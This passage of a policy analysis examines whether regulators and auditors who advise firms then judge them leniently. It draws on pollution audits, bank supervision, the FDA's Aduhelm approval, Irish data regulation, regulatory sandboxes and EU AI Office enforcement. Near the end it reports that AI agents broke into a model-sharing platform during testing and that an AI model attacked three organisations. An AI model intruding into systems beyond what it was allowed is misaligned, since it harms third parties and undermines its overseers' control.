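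The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. The pollution board threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. An honest auditor was therefore a threat mainly to the dirtiest plants. Accurate AI evaluations would probably also change developers' behaviour most where somebody acts on a bad result.

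The experiment tested changes to who chose, paid and checked the auditor as a single package, so Duflo and colleagues could not separate their effects. Auditors reported much more pollution when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests the bonus mattered, but something else could have changed at the same time. Random assignment might have achieved little without the back-checks, because a plant could still have bribed its auditor.

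The experiment also didn't test whether advising makes an auditor lenient. Auditors under both systems had to recommend ways to control pollution, so a difference in advisory duties can't explain the change in their honesty. People who give advice can evidently report much more truthfully when their income no longer depends on pleasing the client. But these auditors were measuring chimney emissions, not judging filters they had designed, so the self-review threat was weak. The reforms included nothing that would have removed a strong self-review threat.

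### What carries over to AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI audit firms keep strict boundaries between auditing and consulting, but they would still let audit reports include recommendations, as Gujarat's auditors did. The evidence gives some support for treating recommendations differently from consulting. A recommendation at the end of an audit creates no new fee and comes after the auditor has reached a verdict. If the developer follows it, a self-review threat arises at the next audit, but that threat would be much stronger if the auditor had also sold the developer help with carrying out the recommendation.

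Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms to avoid relying on any one client for a large share of their revenue. They doubt that AI auditors could stay below the 10% or 15% limit often used in other professions. With about five frontier developers, a firm that earned all its revenue from auditing them would receive an average of 20% from each. To keep each at 10%, it would have to earn half its revenue elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may need to be higher for AI, or that firms could take on other clients and other kinds of work. A firm that consulted for companies it does not audit would depend less on any one developer, but the consulting might distract its staff as Beardsley and colleagues describe.

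They accept that the small pool of experts may require exceptions. Someone who recently left a developer could do a narrow technical task for an audit as a subcontractor, but should not lead the audit. A lead auditor should not directly own shares in the company being audited.

Brundage and colleagues think a rule that fees must not depend on the result is not enough, because an auditor may still hope for future work. They list other sources of payment, including insurers, business customers in high-stakes sectors, an industry levy and a pool run by a regulator. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a reason to want accurate findings, although it might also welcome pessimistic ones that justify higher premiums. A regulator's pool would be closest to the Gujarat system. Brundage and colleagues cite little evidence on how well these alternatives work and do not yet recommend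 any, but in January 2026 they called for progress towards one by the end of the year.

Back-checks would be harder to copy in AI evaluation. The engineers in Gujarat used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, so a large and persistent gap between their readings was suspicious. If one AI evaluator breaks a safeguard in 3% of attempts and another in 8%, the second may simply be more skilled. A regulator that paid evaluators for matching each other's results might lead them all to run the same easy tests. It could instead reward evaluators for finding serious faults that others missed. Back-checkers would also need access to the same version of the model, since an update could change the result.

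Evaluators need a developer's goodwill to get access to its next model, even if they are public institutes that charge nothing or non-profits funded by donations. A cap on fees would not change this. Assigning auditors centrally could remove the pressure, but only if developers had to give access to whichever auditor they were assigned.

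## Whether public regulators go easy on firms they have worked with

A public regulator does not lose a client when it judges a company harshly. Some regulators, including the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), collect fees from the companies they oversee, but a drug company that dislikes the FDA's decision cannot take its application to another American agency. If regulators still go easy on firms they have worked with, the likely causes are familiarity, shared authorship (the source of the self-review threat) and the hope of a career in the industry.

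Each of these causes would produce a different pattern of leniency. Familiarity should make an official lenient about everything a firm does, and increasingly so over time. Shared authorship should make an official lenient only about the parts they helped to shape. If officials are lenient because of their career prospects, the most lenient should tend to be the ones who get the jobs.

### Examiners inside banks

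The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest American banks and stations examiners in their offices. In the late spring of 2009, after the financial crisis, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study risks to the banking system as a whole, as Beim (2014) later told the Senate. His report also covered the New York Fed itself. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), staff had told him that supervisors deferred too much to banks, and so looked less hard for problems and followed them up less forcefully. One supervisor said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers asked Beim to remove the remark, and he refused.

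An examiner is unlikely to make close friends at a bank in three weeks. If the supervisor was right, newcomers were probably learning deference from their colleagues at the Fed. Moving examiners between banks would do little to prevent that, because their replacements would come from the same office.

The New York Fed then hired a wave of expert examiners. One was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had spent more than 13 years helping banks comply with rules. The New York Fed placed her at the investment bank Goldman Sachs and fired her after seven months. Segarra sued, claiming that her bosses had punished her for refusing to back down from a negative finding about Goldman. ProPublica reported that a judge dismissed the case because the facts did not fit the law she had sued under, so no court has decided who was right. In a statement quoted by PBS, the New York Fed said it had fired her only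 for her performance.

Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations between November 2011 and May 2012, some of which appear in ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes*. The most senior Fed official at Goldman described one of the bank's deals as "legal but shady", according to This American Life's *The Secret Recordings of Carmen Segarra*, and a supervisor told Segarra how an examiner should talk and act to succeed at the Fed. When the recordings came out in 2014, Dudley told senators that supervision was stronger than ever. The Federal Reserve Board announced a review of whether examiners' views were reaching senior officials, according to ProPublica.

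The recordings are better evidence of how examiners talked than of what they let banks get away with. Segarra chose what to record, and the 46 hours she recorded are about 4% of a full-time job over seven months. If the deal was legal, the Fed may also have had little to enforce. But the supervisor's career advice fits what Beim had heard about deference spreading within the office.

### What the banking statistics add

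In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) compared how state and federal supervisors judged the same banks. Many American banks hold a charter from their state, and state and federal supervisors take turns examining them on a fixed schedule, so federal examiners don't come only when a bank is in trouble. The study found that federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often as state supervisors did. When federal supervisors were in charge, banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits, and held more capital. The tougher supervisor probably made banks admit to losses they already had, since the loans are unlikely to have got worse each time federal examiners arrived.

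A later version of the study, summarised by Seru in *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation*, attributed the gap to the supervisors' institutional design and incentives. State supervisors gave more weight to the local economy and had fewer resources, and the researchers found no support for the idea that they were seeking jobs at banks. A state official who worries that a downgrade will cut lending to local businesses has a reason to be lenient even toward a bank they have never advised, so the gap may not come from familiarity, even though state supervisors work more locally.

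Banks that have more contact with their supervisors can also be safer. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), New York Fed economists Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser used records of how supervisors spent their time. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get extra attention, so a medium-sized bank gets more if the other banks in its district are small. Banks that got this extra attention made safer loans and suffered less in downturns, but did not grow more slowly or earn less. If frequent contact generally led supervisors to go easy on banks, the extra attention should not have made banks more cautious.

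Close contact may help because examiners learn more. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) studied confidential ratings of 2,593 American bank holding companies and found that supervision produced useful information beyond what the banks disclosed publicly. The amount depended on the examiners' access to soft information, such as impressions of a bank's managers that are hard to put into figures. But a rating also includes the examiner's judgement about how much each fact matters. Supervisors close to a bank could therefore know more about it and still judge it too kindly.

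The evidence on careers is mixed. Liberty Street Economics (2015), the New York Fed's research blog, explains that if regulators went easy on banks in return for jobs, fewer of them should move to banks when enforcement is tough. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, found that more people left regulation at such times. They preferred a theory they call regulatory schooling, in which banks hire regulators for their knowledge of the rules, so officials who want those jobs gain from complicated, strictly enforced rules. But the study compared total staff flows with enforcement in each state, so it could not show whether the officials who left had been lenient themselves.

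People also move the other way, from banks to regulators. Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues (2022) studied supervisory authorities in selected EU countries whose top officials had worked in finance. The share prices of supervised banks reacted as if investors expected these officials to be friendlier than former civil servants or academics. Banks under authorities that relied more on finance professionals also tended to have less capital and grow faster. The researchers call this only suggestive evidence of leniency, because governments may appoint such people where banks already have more influence. AI institutes that recruit from developers therefore have reason to watch the habits recruits bring with them as well as the jobs they may want next.

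American auditors have also found gaps in the safeguards against capture. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and supervises about 3,300 institutions, rotates its examiners-in-charge. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDIC did not require some case managers to rotate, although they have important decision-making powers. Examiners told the GAO about biased behaviour by managers and potentially inappropriate informal meetings, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. The GAO was still urging the FDIC to rotate case managers in a letter reported in Starling Insights' *US GAO Urges FDIC to Rotate Case Manager Examiners* (2026). In 2020, the GAO had also found that the FDIC had no process for learning where departing staff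 were going to work, so the agency could not tell which of their past examinations needed review.

### The FDA and Aduhelm

In March 2019 the drug company Biogen stopped two large trials of Aduhelm, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, after an independent analysis suggested they would fail. Two months later, at a conference, Biogen's head of research shared findings from the trials with Billy Dunn, director of the FDA's neuroscience office. In June the FDA and Biogen agreed to analyse the data together in a working group. One trial seemed to show that the drug slowed patients' decline, but the other did not.

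Over the next year, the FDA and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges, according to the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce's *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022). The committees' staff investigated for 18 months and reviewed more than 500,000 pages, but could not establish the full number of contacts. The FDA had no official record of at least 66 of the calls and email exchanges. Biogen kept the records of the working group's meetings and emailed them to the agency.

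FDA statisticians were in the working group at first. In September 2019 one of them concluded that the data did not provide substantial evidence that the drug worked. From about October, after the statisticians raised concerns, nobody invited them to further meetings.

Biogen applied for approval in July 2020, and the FDA called a meeting of outside advisers for 6 November. The FDA and the company usually send advisers separate documents. This time they wrote one together, which the agency had done only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. Biogen saw drafts of the FDA's responses to its arguments. In October FDA staff asked Biogen to take a paragraph the FDA had written and move it into the company's part of the document. The statisticians received a draft two or three days before their comments were due.

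None of the 11 advisers recommended approval. In April 2021 an internal FDA council also gave unfavourable feedback. Three weeks later the FDA told Biogen that it would consider accelerated approval, which allows the agency to rely on an indirect sign of benefit, in this case that Aduhelm removed plaques from the brain. The FDA had never asked its outside advisers to consider that route. On 7 June it approved the drug for people with Alzheimer's disease in general, although Biogen had tested it only on people in the early stages of the disease. Three of the advisers resigned in protest.

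The consumer group Public Citizen complained in December 2020 that the FDA had collaborated too closely with Biogen, and the FDA reviewed its own conduct the following spring. The reviewers found no evidence that the contacts before Biogen's application were inappropriate, given the need for new treatments. But they found that the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects" and that a joint document was the wrong choice when the agency's own experts disagreed. After the congressional report, the FDA defended frequent contact with companies as "the agency's job" (Fortune, 2022). It also told ABC News that it had approved Aduhelm on the scientific evidence and had begun making changes in line with the committees' recommendations (Good Morning America).

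The statisticians are the closest thing to a comparison group. They worked for the same agency as the neurologists who stayed in the working group and had access to the same trials, but they were more sceptical. However, they had doubts before the invitations stopped, so reduced contact with Biogen cannot explain their scepticism. The neurologists may likewise have been hopeful from the start. Dunn thought that the successful trial might be "a home run", and the FDA agreed to the working group before anyone had finished analysing the data. Officials who already believe in a drug may choose to work closely with its maker, and the record would look much the same if working together had convinced them.

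The harm done by the joint document is more certain. The FDA's reviewers found that it gave too little weight to the statisticians' view and seemed to favour approval. The document also made it hard for the advisers to tell which arguments were the company's. An AI institute that wrote a joint safety report with a developer would cause the same problem for ministers or customers who relied on the report.

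Later events do not settle whether the FDA was biased. Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, restricted its coverage of Aduhelm to patients in approved studies, and Biogen gave up the drug in 2024. But in 2022 a similar drug, lecanemab, slowed patients' decline in a large trial, so the FDA had some basis for believing that removing plaques could help, even if the evidence for Aduhelm was weak.

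### The Irish regulator and Facebook

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data, such as the user's consent or the need to carry out a contract. Facebook had relied on consent to show people personalised advertising. As the GDPR took effect, Facebook switched to contract, arguing that personalised advertising was part of the service it had agreed to provide. Anyone who refused the new terms could not use Facebook.

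That same day the Austrian campaign group noyb filed complaints, which went to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) because Facebook's European headquarters are in Ireland. Two years later noyb revealed that the DPC and Facebook had held ten meetings before the law took effect. Noyb's chairman, Max Schrems, objected that the DPC had apparently engaged with Facebook on the plan and was "now supposed to independently review it". He was accusing the DPC of self-review, though noyb also compared the meetings to secret tax deals.

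Facebook cited the meetings in its defence. In September 2018 it told the DPC that it had "not materially changed its compliance approach since these meetings", according to noyb's *Overview over Cooperation between Irish DPC and Facebook* (2021). It later told an Austrian court that it had developed its legal framework after extensive consultation with the DPC. The DPC would not release its records of the meetings, so outsiders could not check either claim.

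An official at the Data Protection Commission (DPC) denied that the meetings were secret and said that it regularly met companies from all sectors, according to CDRinfo's *EU Privacy Watchdog Accused of Delaying Probe Procedures Against Facebook*. In its *Statement from DPC regarding allegations made in media publications* (2021), the DPC said that it had given only high-level feedback, had never approved or helped to develop Facebook's position, and had discussed the contract basis only to probe the company's reasoning. It added that one meeting took place at another country's authority, with several European regulators present.

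Both accounts could be largely true. If the DPC asked questions and raised no firm objection, Facebook's lawyers may have taken that as encouragement, even though nobody at the DPC had approved anything.

The DPC's later conduct gave critics another argument. It led the drafting of European guidelines on when companies could rely on a contract. In October 2018, according to noyb, it circulated a draft that took a broad view and used social networks as examples. Other authorities objected strongly. The DPC confirms that they rejected its position, but says that it had reached that position in good faith, partly from the common law of contract, and that it then rewrote the draft to reflect the majority view. The final guidelines of October 2019 were stricter.

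Two years later the DPC returned to its broad view in a draft decision on Facebook. It proposed fines because Facebook had not told users clearly which legal basis it relied on, but accepted that the company could in principle rely on a contract. Ten of the 47 other authorities objected to parts of the drafts on Facebook and Instagram, according to the DPC's *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* (Facebook's parent company had by then changed its name to Meta).

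The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national authorities settle such disputes, overruled the DPC in December 2022. It decided that Meta had no legal basis for using the data in this way, because personalised advertising was not a core part of the service. It also ordered higher fines. According to the EDPB's *Facebook and Instagram decisions* (2023), the DPC had proposed at most €36 million for Facebook and €23 million for Instagram, and the final fines were €210 million and €180 million. The DPC announced the total of €390 million in January 2023. In noyb's *Meta prohibited from use of personal data for advertising* (2023), Schrems accused Ireland of siding with Meta and delaying enforcement for more than four years.

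The new total was more than six times the proposed maximum, but part of the increase was for breaches that the board had added, so the ratio overstates any leniency. The fines for the breaches that the DPC did find are better evidence, and the board considered those too low. Shared authorship would explain why the DPC defended the legal basis it had discussed with Facebook, but not why it proposed low fines for unclear information. Familiarity could explain both, as could a national interest in keeping a large employer happy or a sincere belief that the law required less than other authorities thought. The DPC says it argued its legal view openly among regulators, which a body doing a secret favour would probably have avoided.

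The board had also ordered the DPC to open a wider investigation of Meta's use of data, and the DPC challenged the board's power to do so. The EU's General Court dismissed the challenge in January 2025, as RTÉ reported, and ordered the DPC to pay the board's costs, according to The Irish Times' *European court dismisses Irish watchdog's case against EU data board* (2025). Other regulators corrected the original verdict, but more than four years after the complaint. Millions of people could be using a faulty AI model long before a similar procedure ended.

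### Cases that came out differently

People know about these cases because something went wrong. When a regulator works closely with a company and then makes an uncontroversial decision, nobody investigates its emails for 18 months. If nearly every company has close contact with its regulator, nearly every bad decision will follow close contact. Among the recent European cancer medicines, where 55 of 60 applicants had taken advice, about 11 in every 12 bad approvals would come after advice even if the advice made no difference to the quality of decisions.

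Regulators do refuse products after working closely with their makers. In 2016 the EMA accepted Aduhelm into a scheme that gives developers of promising medicines earlier and closer contact with the agency. In December 2021 the EMA's committee recommended refusing the drug, based on the same trials that Biogen had submitted to the FDA. Biogen withdrew its European application the following April. Its contact with the EMA may well have been less intense than in the American working group.

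The FDA has also refused to approve a treatment after working with its developer. In 2017 it designated an MDMA treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder as a breakthrough therapy, which entitles a developer to intensive guidance. It also agreed in writing to the design of the final trials. In August 2024 it refused approval and asked for another trial. Some applications in the study by Hofer and colleagues also failed even though the companies had followed the EMA's advice.

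Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is only a partial counter-example. In May 2023 it announced that Meta had broken the law by continuing to transfer Europeans' data to the United States, and fined the company €1.2 billion, the largest fine under the GDPR at the time (Data Protection Commission, 2023). But the DPC had proposed to suspend the transfers without a fine, and the European Data Protection Board made it impose one.

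A refusal shows that close contact does not always produce a favourable verdict. It is weaker evidence about borderline cases, where a small bias is most likely to change the result. An official may reject a plainly bad product from a company they like and still give that company the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is mixed.

### How to make a fair comparison

Researchers would need to take all of a regulator's decisions from a given period and record how much contact it had with the company before each one. They would also have to account for the reasons for that contact, because companies with difficult products may ask for more help. Europe's data protection system already produces some useful material. In cross-border cases, the lead authority sends its draft decision to other authorities, so researchers could check whether those authorities ask for tougher action more often when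 the lead authority has advised the company beforehand.

They would also need a measure of success that the regulator does not control. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) points out that modern bank failures usually involve a decision by supervisors. A lenient supervisor can therefore keep a weak bank open longer and, for a while, look effective by a simple count of failures. A count of AI safety incidents would have the same flaw if the evaluator helped decide what qualified as an incident.

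The rotation of American bank supervisors suggests a better test for AI. Whenever the British and American institutes both examine a new safeguard, a coin toss could decide which one advises the developer. The other would stay out of the repairs, and then both would judge the result separately. Each institute would advise about half the time, so a difference in their general strictness would not distort the comparison.

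Even a large bias would take time to detect. Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and the institutes judge one safeguard on each model. After two years they have judged 40 safeguards and agreed on 30. If advising has no effect, the adviser should be the more lenient judge in about five of the other ten. A split of eight to two or more uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance about one time in nine. A split of nine to one would be much more convincing, because one at least that uneven would happen by chance only about one time in 47.

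The adviser might also be right to be more lenient, since it knows the safeguard better. To test this, a third team would have to attack the safeguards the institutes disagreed on, without knowing which institute had passed them.

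## Whether a regulator is bound by the advice it gave

Even an unbiased regulator may find it hard to punish a company for following its advice. In the pathogen case, suppose a regulator proposes the second filter, the developer builds it, and six months later somebody finds an easy way around it. If the regulator has to stand by its advice, the developer can defend itself by saying it built what the regulator asked for. If the regulator can change its mind freely, the developer may have wasted its money, and other developers will take the regulator's future advice less seriously.

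In English and EU law, a company that gets a clear and specific assurance from a public body may have a legitimate expectation that the body will honor it, and a court can enforce that expectation. The body can still depart from the assurance if it has a strong enough public reason, and a company cannot enforce a vague remark or an assurance that contradicts the law.

This gives regulators a reason to be vague. Nobody can hold a regulator to the advice that a filter should be "robust", but such advice doesn't help an engineer.

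Whether advice should bind depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a developer would have to spend £20 million rebuilding a safeguard if the regulator withdrew its advice. There is a 10% chance that the advice is wrong, and a 5% chance that the regulator withdraws it although it was right, perhaps because new staff take a different view. If the advice doesn't bind, it costs the developer £3 million on average. If it does bind, the developer pays nothing, but one time in ten the public has to live with a faulty safeguard. Binding advice is cheaper overall if the harm from that safeguard is below £30 million. More generally, if *w* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *v* the chance that the regulator withdraws good advice, and *R* the cost of rebuilding, the harm *H* has to satisfy

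*H* < *R* × (1 + *v* / *w*).

£30 million is far more than the harm a badly chosen acne cream would do and far less than the harm from an epidemic. A regulator can also partly bind itself by promising not to fine a developer for following its advice, while keeping the power to order a repair at the developer's expense.

### The sandbox in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses this compromise in its regulatory sandboxes. Under the amended rules in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, a company and a national authority first agree on a plan for developing and testing a product for a limited time before it goes on sale. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*, the plan covers aims, conditions, timetable and methods. The authority must answer applications within three months, and small companies normally take part for free.

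The authority then tells the company what it expects and how to meet the Act's requirements. It also helps identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and work out whether the company's remedies are effective. This puts it on at least the second rung of involvement, and on the third if it suggests a remedy. If testing reveals a significant risk that nobody can effectively reduce, the authority can suspend the tests or end the company's participation, and must tell the EU AI Office.

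At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did and what both sides learned. If the company asks, the authority also provides written proof of the activities the company completed successfully. The company can show these documents to the bodies that later certify or police its product, which must take them "positively into account". Under the Act, the later judge must therefore give the adviser's work some favourable weight, even if the two are different bodies.

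The authorities may not fine a prospective provider under the Act if it kept to the sandbox's plan and terms and followed the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection also covers fines under other laws, such as data protection law, if the authority responsible for that law actively took part in the sandbox and gave guidance on complying with it.

Suppose a start-up tests software that ranks job applicants. At the authority's suggestion, it checks whether the software treats men and women equally, and it corrects a fault. It later turns out that the software marks down applicants who took career breaks because of illness. The authority can't fine the start-up under the Act if the start-up followed the guidance in good faith. The start-up could hardly claim good faith if it had known about the problem and kept quiet. The authority can still order the start-up to fix the software,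 and the start-up remains liable for damage its experiment causes to other people.

It is not entirely clear from Article 57 who is protected from fines, or for how long. The article makes both existing and prospective providers liable for damage, but mentions only prospective providers when it rules out fines. It also sets no end date for the protection. A company that changed its software substantially after leaving the sandbox would struggle to argue that it was still following the guidance.

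Outsiders will find it hard to check whether a company earned its protection. The exit report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree, and even the European Commission needs the company's agreement to see it. Authorities must publish annual reports or summaries of them, but these cover the sandbox as a whole.

Under Article 57, authorities must also use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation". This resembles the duty to promote aviation that Congress gave the FAA, and it applies when an authority may have to decide whether to be strict with a company it has guided.

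### A later deadline and unfinished rules

EU member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to open at least one sandbox each. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the deadline to 2 August 2027, so a country without a sandbox in December 2026 is not yet breaking the law. Some countries started early. Denmark opened an AI sandbox in 2024, initially to help organisations with data protection law, and Spain chose 12 AI systems for a trial sandbox in 2025.

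The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator of networks such as electricity and telecoms, says in *AI regulatory sandboxes* that the purpose of the sandboxes is to settle new and complex legal questions before a product reaches the market. Companies most want firm answers to these questions, but a regulator is also most likely to change its mind about them.

The European Commission has to set common rules for all the sandboxes. Its draft covered how authorities should set up, run and supervise them, and the EU's data protection supervisor gave a formal opinion on it in March (EDPS, 2026). The Commission had still not adopted the rules when the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) appeared in April. In July the amending regulation added to what the rules must contain, including how data protection authorities take part.

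Companies might also look for the most lenient sandbox. The common rules are supposed to give participation the same legal effects throughout the EU. If they do, a company could follow undemanding advice in one country and be safe from fines in the other 26. An authority that wanted to attract start-ups would have a reason to offer such advice, while much of the harm might occur in other countries. Ireland's dealings with Facebook raised a similar worry, but in that case the other authorities could object to a draft decision before it took effect. In a sandbox, the company gets its guidance first, and the other authorities may learn of it only after something goes wrong.

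### Two British sandboxes

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, opened its sandbox in 2016, and many countries have since copied it. The FCA can protect a firm in several ways, some of which bind the regulator more firmly than others.

The FCA can give a firm individual guidance on how a rule applies to its product. If the firm acts on written guidance in the circumstances the guidance was meant for, the FCA treats it as having complied with the rule. A customer who lost money can still sue, because the guidance doesn't affect other people's rights. If the firm described its product inaccurately, the guidance gives it little protection, because the actual circumstances differ from those the guidance was meant for.

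If the firm can't comply, the FCA can waive or modify one of its own rules, but it can't waive an Act of Parliament. It must be satisfied that the rule would be unduly burdensome or would not achieve its purpose, and that the change won't harm the FCA's objectives. It normally publishes these waivers, so competitors can see them and ask for the same treatment.

For cases that neither method fits, the FCA can issue a no-action letter. In it, the FCA promises not to discipline the firm for unexpected problems during the test, as long as the firm is open with the FCA, keeps to the agreed limits and treats customers fairly. The promise lasts only as long as the test, which runs for a few months and which the FCA can stop early. It doesn't commit the FCA to accepting the product afterwards.

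Most research on the sandbox is about whether it helps firms. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2020), Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr, Leonardo Gambacorta and colleagues compared firms that entered with firms that had not, using the fact that the FCA admitted them in successive groups. Firms that entered raised about 15% more capital over the next two years, and their chance of raising any capital rose by about 50%. The effect was larger for small and young firms, which investors know least about.

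Those figures don't measure safety. An investor may put money into a firm because the FCA has checked its product, or because the FCA has made a fine less likely, and the data wouldn't distinguish the two. A loan app could attract investors and still trap its customers in debt. To find out whether the advice protected customers, researchers would need to compare their complaints, compensation payments and losses at sandbox firms with those at similar firms outside the sandbox.

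The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, opened its sandbox in 2019 and promised less. A company that accidentally broke data protection law during the test would not face immediate action if it had kept to the agreed plan. When it left the sandbox, a company could receive a statement of regulatory comfort, in which the ICO said it had seen no sign, in the information the company provided, that the product would break data protection law.

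Such a statement may reassure a hospital thinking of buying the product, but it doesn't certify the product or stop the ICO from acting later. It also depends on what the ICO saw. If the company hadn't mentioned that it kept patients' records longer than necessary, the statement would be accurate but the hospital would still have a problem. France's data regulator promises even less. Under its charter, taking its advice doesn't protect a company from sanctions.

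The ICO has published exit reports on many of its projects. These let other companies learn how it reads the law and let critics compare its advice with its later actions. An EU company could refuse to let anyone publish such a report.

### Utah's staged permission

Utah limits how much it promises at any one time. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, set up under a 2024 law, can relax state rules for a company that agrees to safeguards. In a pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only for a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

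*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a pilot in which doctors supervise the AI less closely as the number of patients grows. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. Doctors then review the AI's decisions afterwards until the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample from then on.

If doctors found no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, the next 400 patients would receive about 12 prescriptions with serious errors before a doctor reviewed them. After 500 prescriptions without a serious error, the upper limit falls to about 0.6%. The calculation assumes that later patients resemble the earlier ones, which may not be true if the company starts advertising to a different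 group.

That risk may be acceptable for acne creams, since most mistakes would be mild and a doctor would soon find them. The schedule would suit dangerous AI models less well, because a safeguard against biological misuse might work for the first 500 users, or the first five million, and then fail with the one who wants to make a weapon. This is why frontier evaluators deliberately attack a model instead of waiting for ordinary use to show that it is safe.

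A published schedule helps an adviser that also judges, because the company knows from the start that permission is provisional and what supervision will follow. It then has less reason to complain of a broken promise if the state later intervenes. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer release a model to a few verified customers, then to more after each round of attacks on the model.

### The EU AI Office and its code

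The EU AI Office comes closest to being both adviser and judge for frontier models. Outside experts drafted the Code of Practice under the office's oversight, in working groups with about a thousand participants. The code covers transparency, copyright and safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories.

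A developer can rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act until a formal European standard replaces the code. The Commission, which includes the Office, found the code adequate in August 2025, so it judged a document that its own staff had helped to produce. The original Act gave this assessment jointly to the Office and a board of member states. The July 2026 amendments gave it to the Commission, which must take close account of the board's opinion. The amendments also removed the Commission's power to approve a code formally and give it general validity across the EU.

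A developer that follows the code has a good argument against a fine but could still be fined. Under much of the safety chapter, developers set their own limits for acceptable risk and explain them. In the pathogen case, a developer could complete every step, decide that six successful attacks in 200 were acceptable, and then find that the Commission disagreed. Under the Act, the Commission must consider commitments made under the code when it sets a fine, so signing should at least reduce any fine.

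The Office had a year to advise developers before it could punish them, because their duties began on 2 August 2025 and its enforcement powers a year later. During that year it held what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues", in which developers explained how they assessed and reduced risks and the Office helped them to improve. It had also said that if new signatories did not carry out every commitment immediately, it would treat this as a good-faith delay, not a breach. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* calls this early supervision "very cooperative". That description comes from the developers' side, since its author, Mätzler, is a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU.

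The dialogues continued after the powers began. The Commission calls them its "first tool of choice" and expects to use them more, keeping formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* quotes an official who wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Ayres and Braithwaite thought a regulator should begin with dialogue, and the Office now also has most of the upper steps of their pyramid.

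The Act also provides a way to make the outcome of such a conversation binding on both sides. Before ordering a developer to reduce a serious risk, the Office may open a structured dialogue. If the developer offers to take certain steps, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The developer then knows what it must do, and a court can read the Commission's written answer, neither of which is true after an informal conversation.

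The Office also has mixed roles outside the dialogues. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced tools for complaints and whistleblowers, which give the Office sources of information besides the developers. It also announced a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, whose work covers both AI adoption and model testing.

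### The first months of enforcement

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the requests covered how developers protect models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

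The requests also covered what developers do with safety recommendations from outsiders. AISI's suggestions are not binding, but a developer that ignored one might now have to explain why to a regulator that can fine it. This could give influence to an adviser without powers, but it might also make developers more careful about whom they invite to test their models.

Virkkunen said that some developers had received no request because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with them. If those developers had given full answers, a formal request would have been unnecessary. But a statement made in a friendly meeting may be easier to revise than a reply to a legal demand, and other companies may conclude that staying close to the Office spares them formal scrutiny. Outsiders can't judge whether the dialogue was an adequate substitute without knowing what these developers disclosed,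 and the Commission has not named them.

Two incidents in the summer strained the cooperative approach. During testing, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and Anthropic reported that its Claude model had attacked three organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control, and mentioned the power to recall them. He said in the same briefing that the Commission was in close contact with both companies (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

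In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information about the breaches. According to a Bloomberg story summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), by early December it was preparing formal investigations, which could start that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. So a year of advice has not stopped the Office from moving towards enforcement against two signatories of its code, though it has not yet fined either. An embarrassing public incident is also an easier reason to act than a weak safeguard that the Office had discussed in private.

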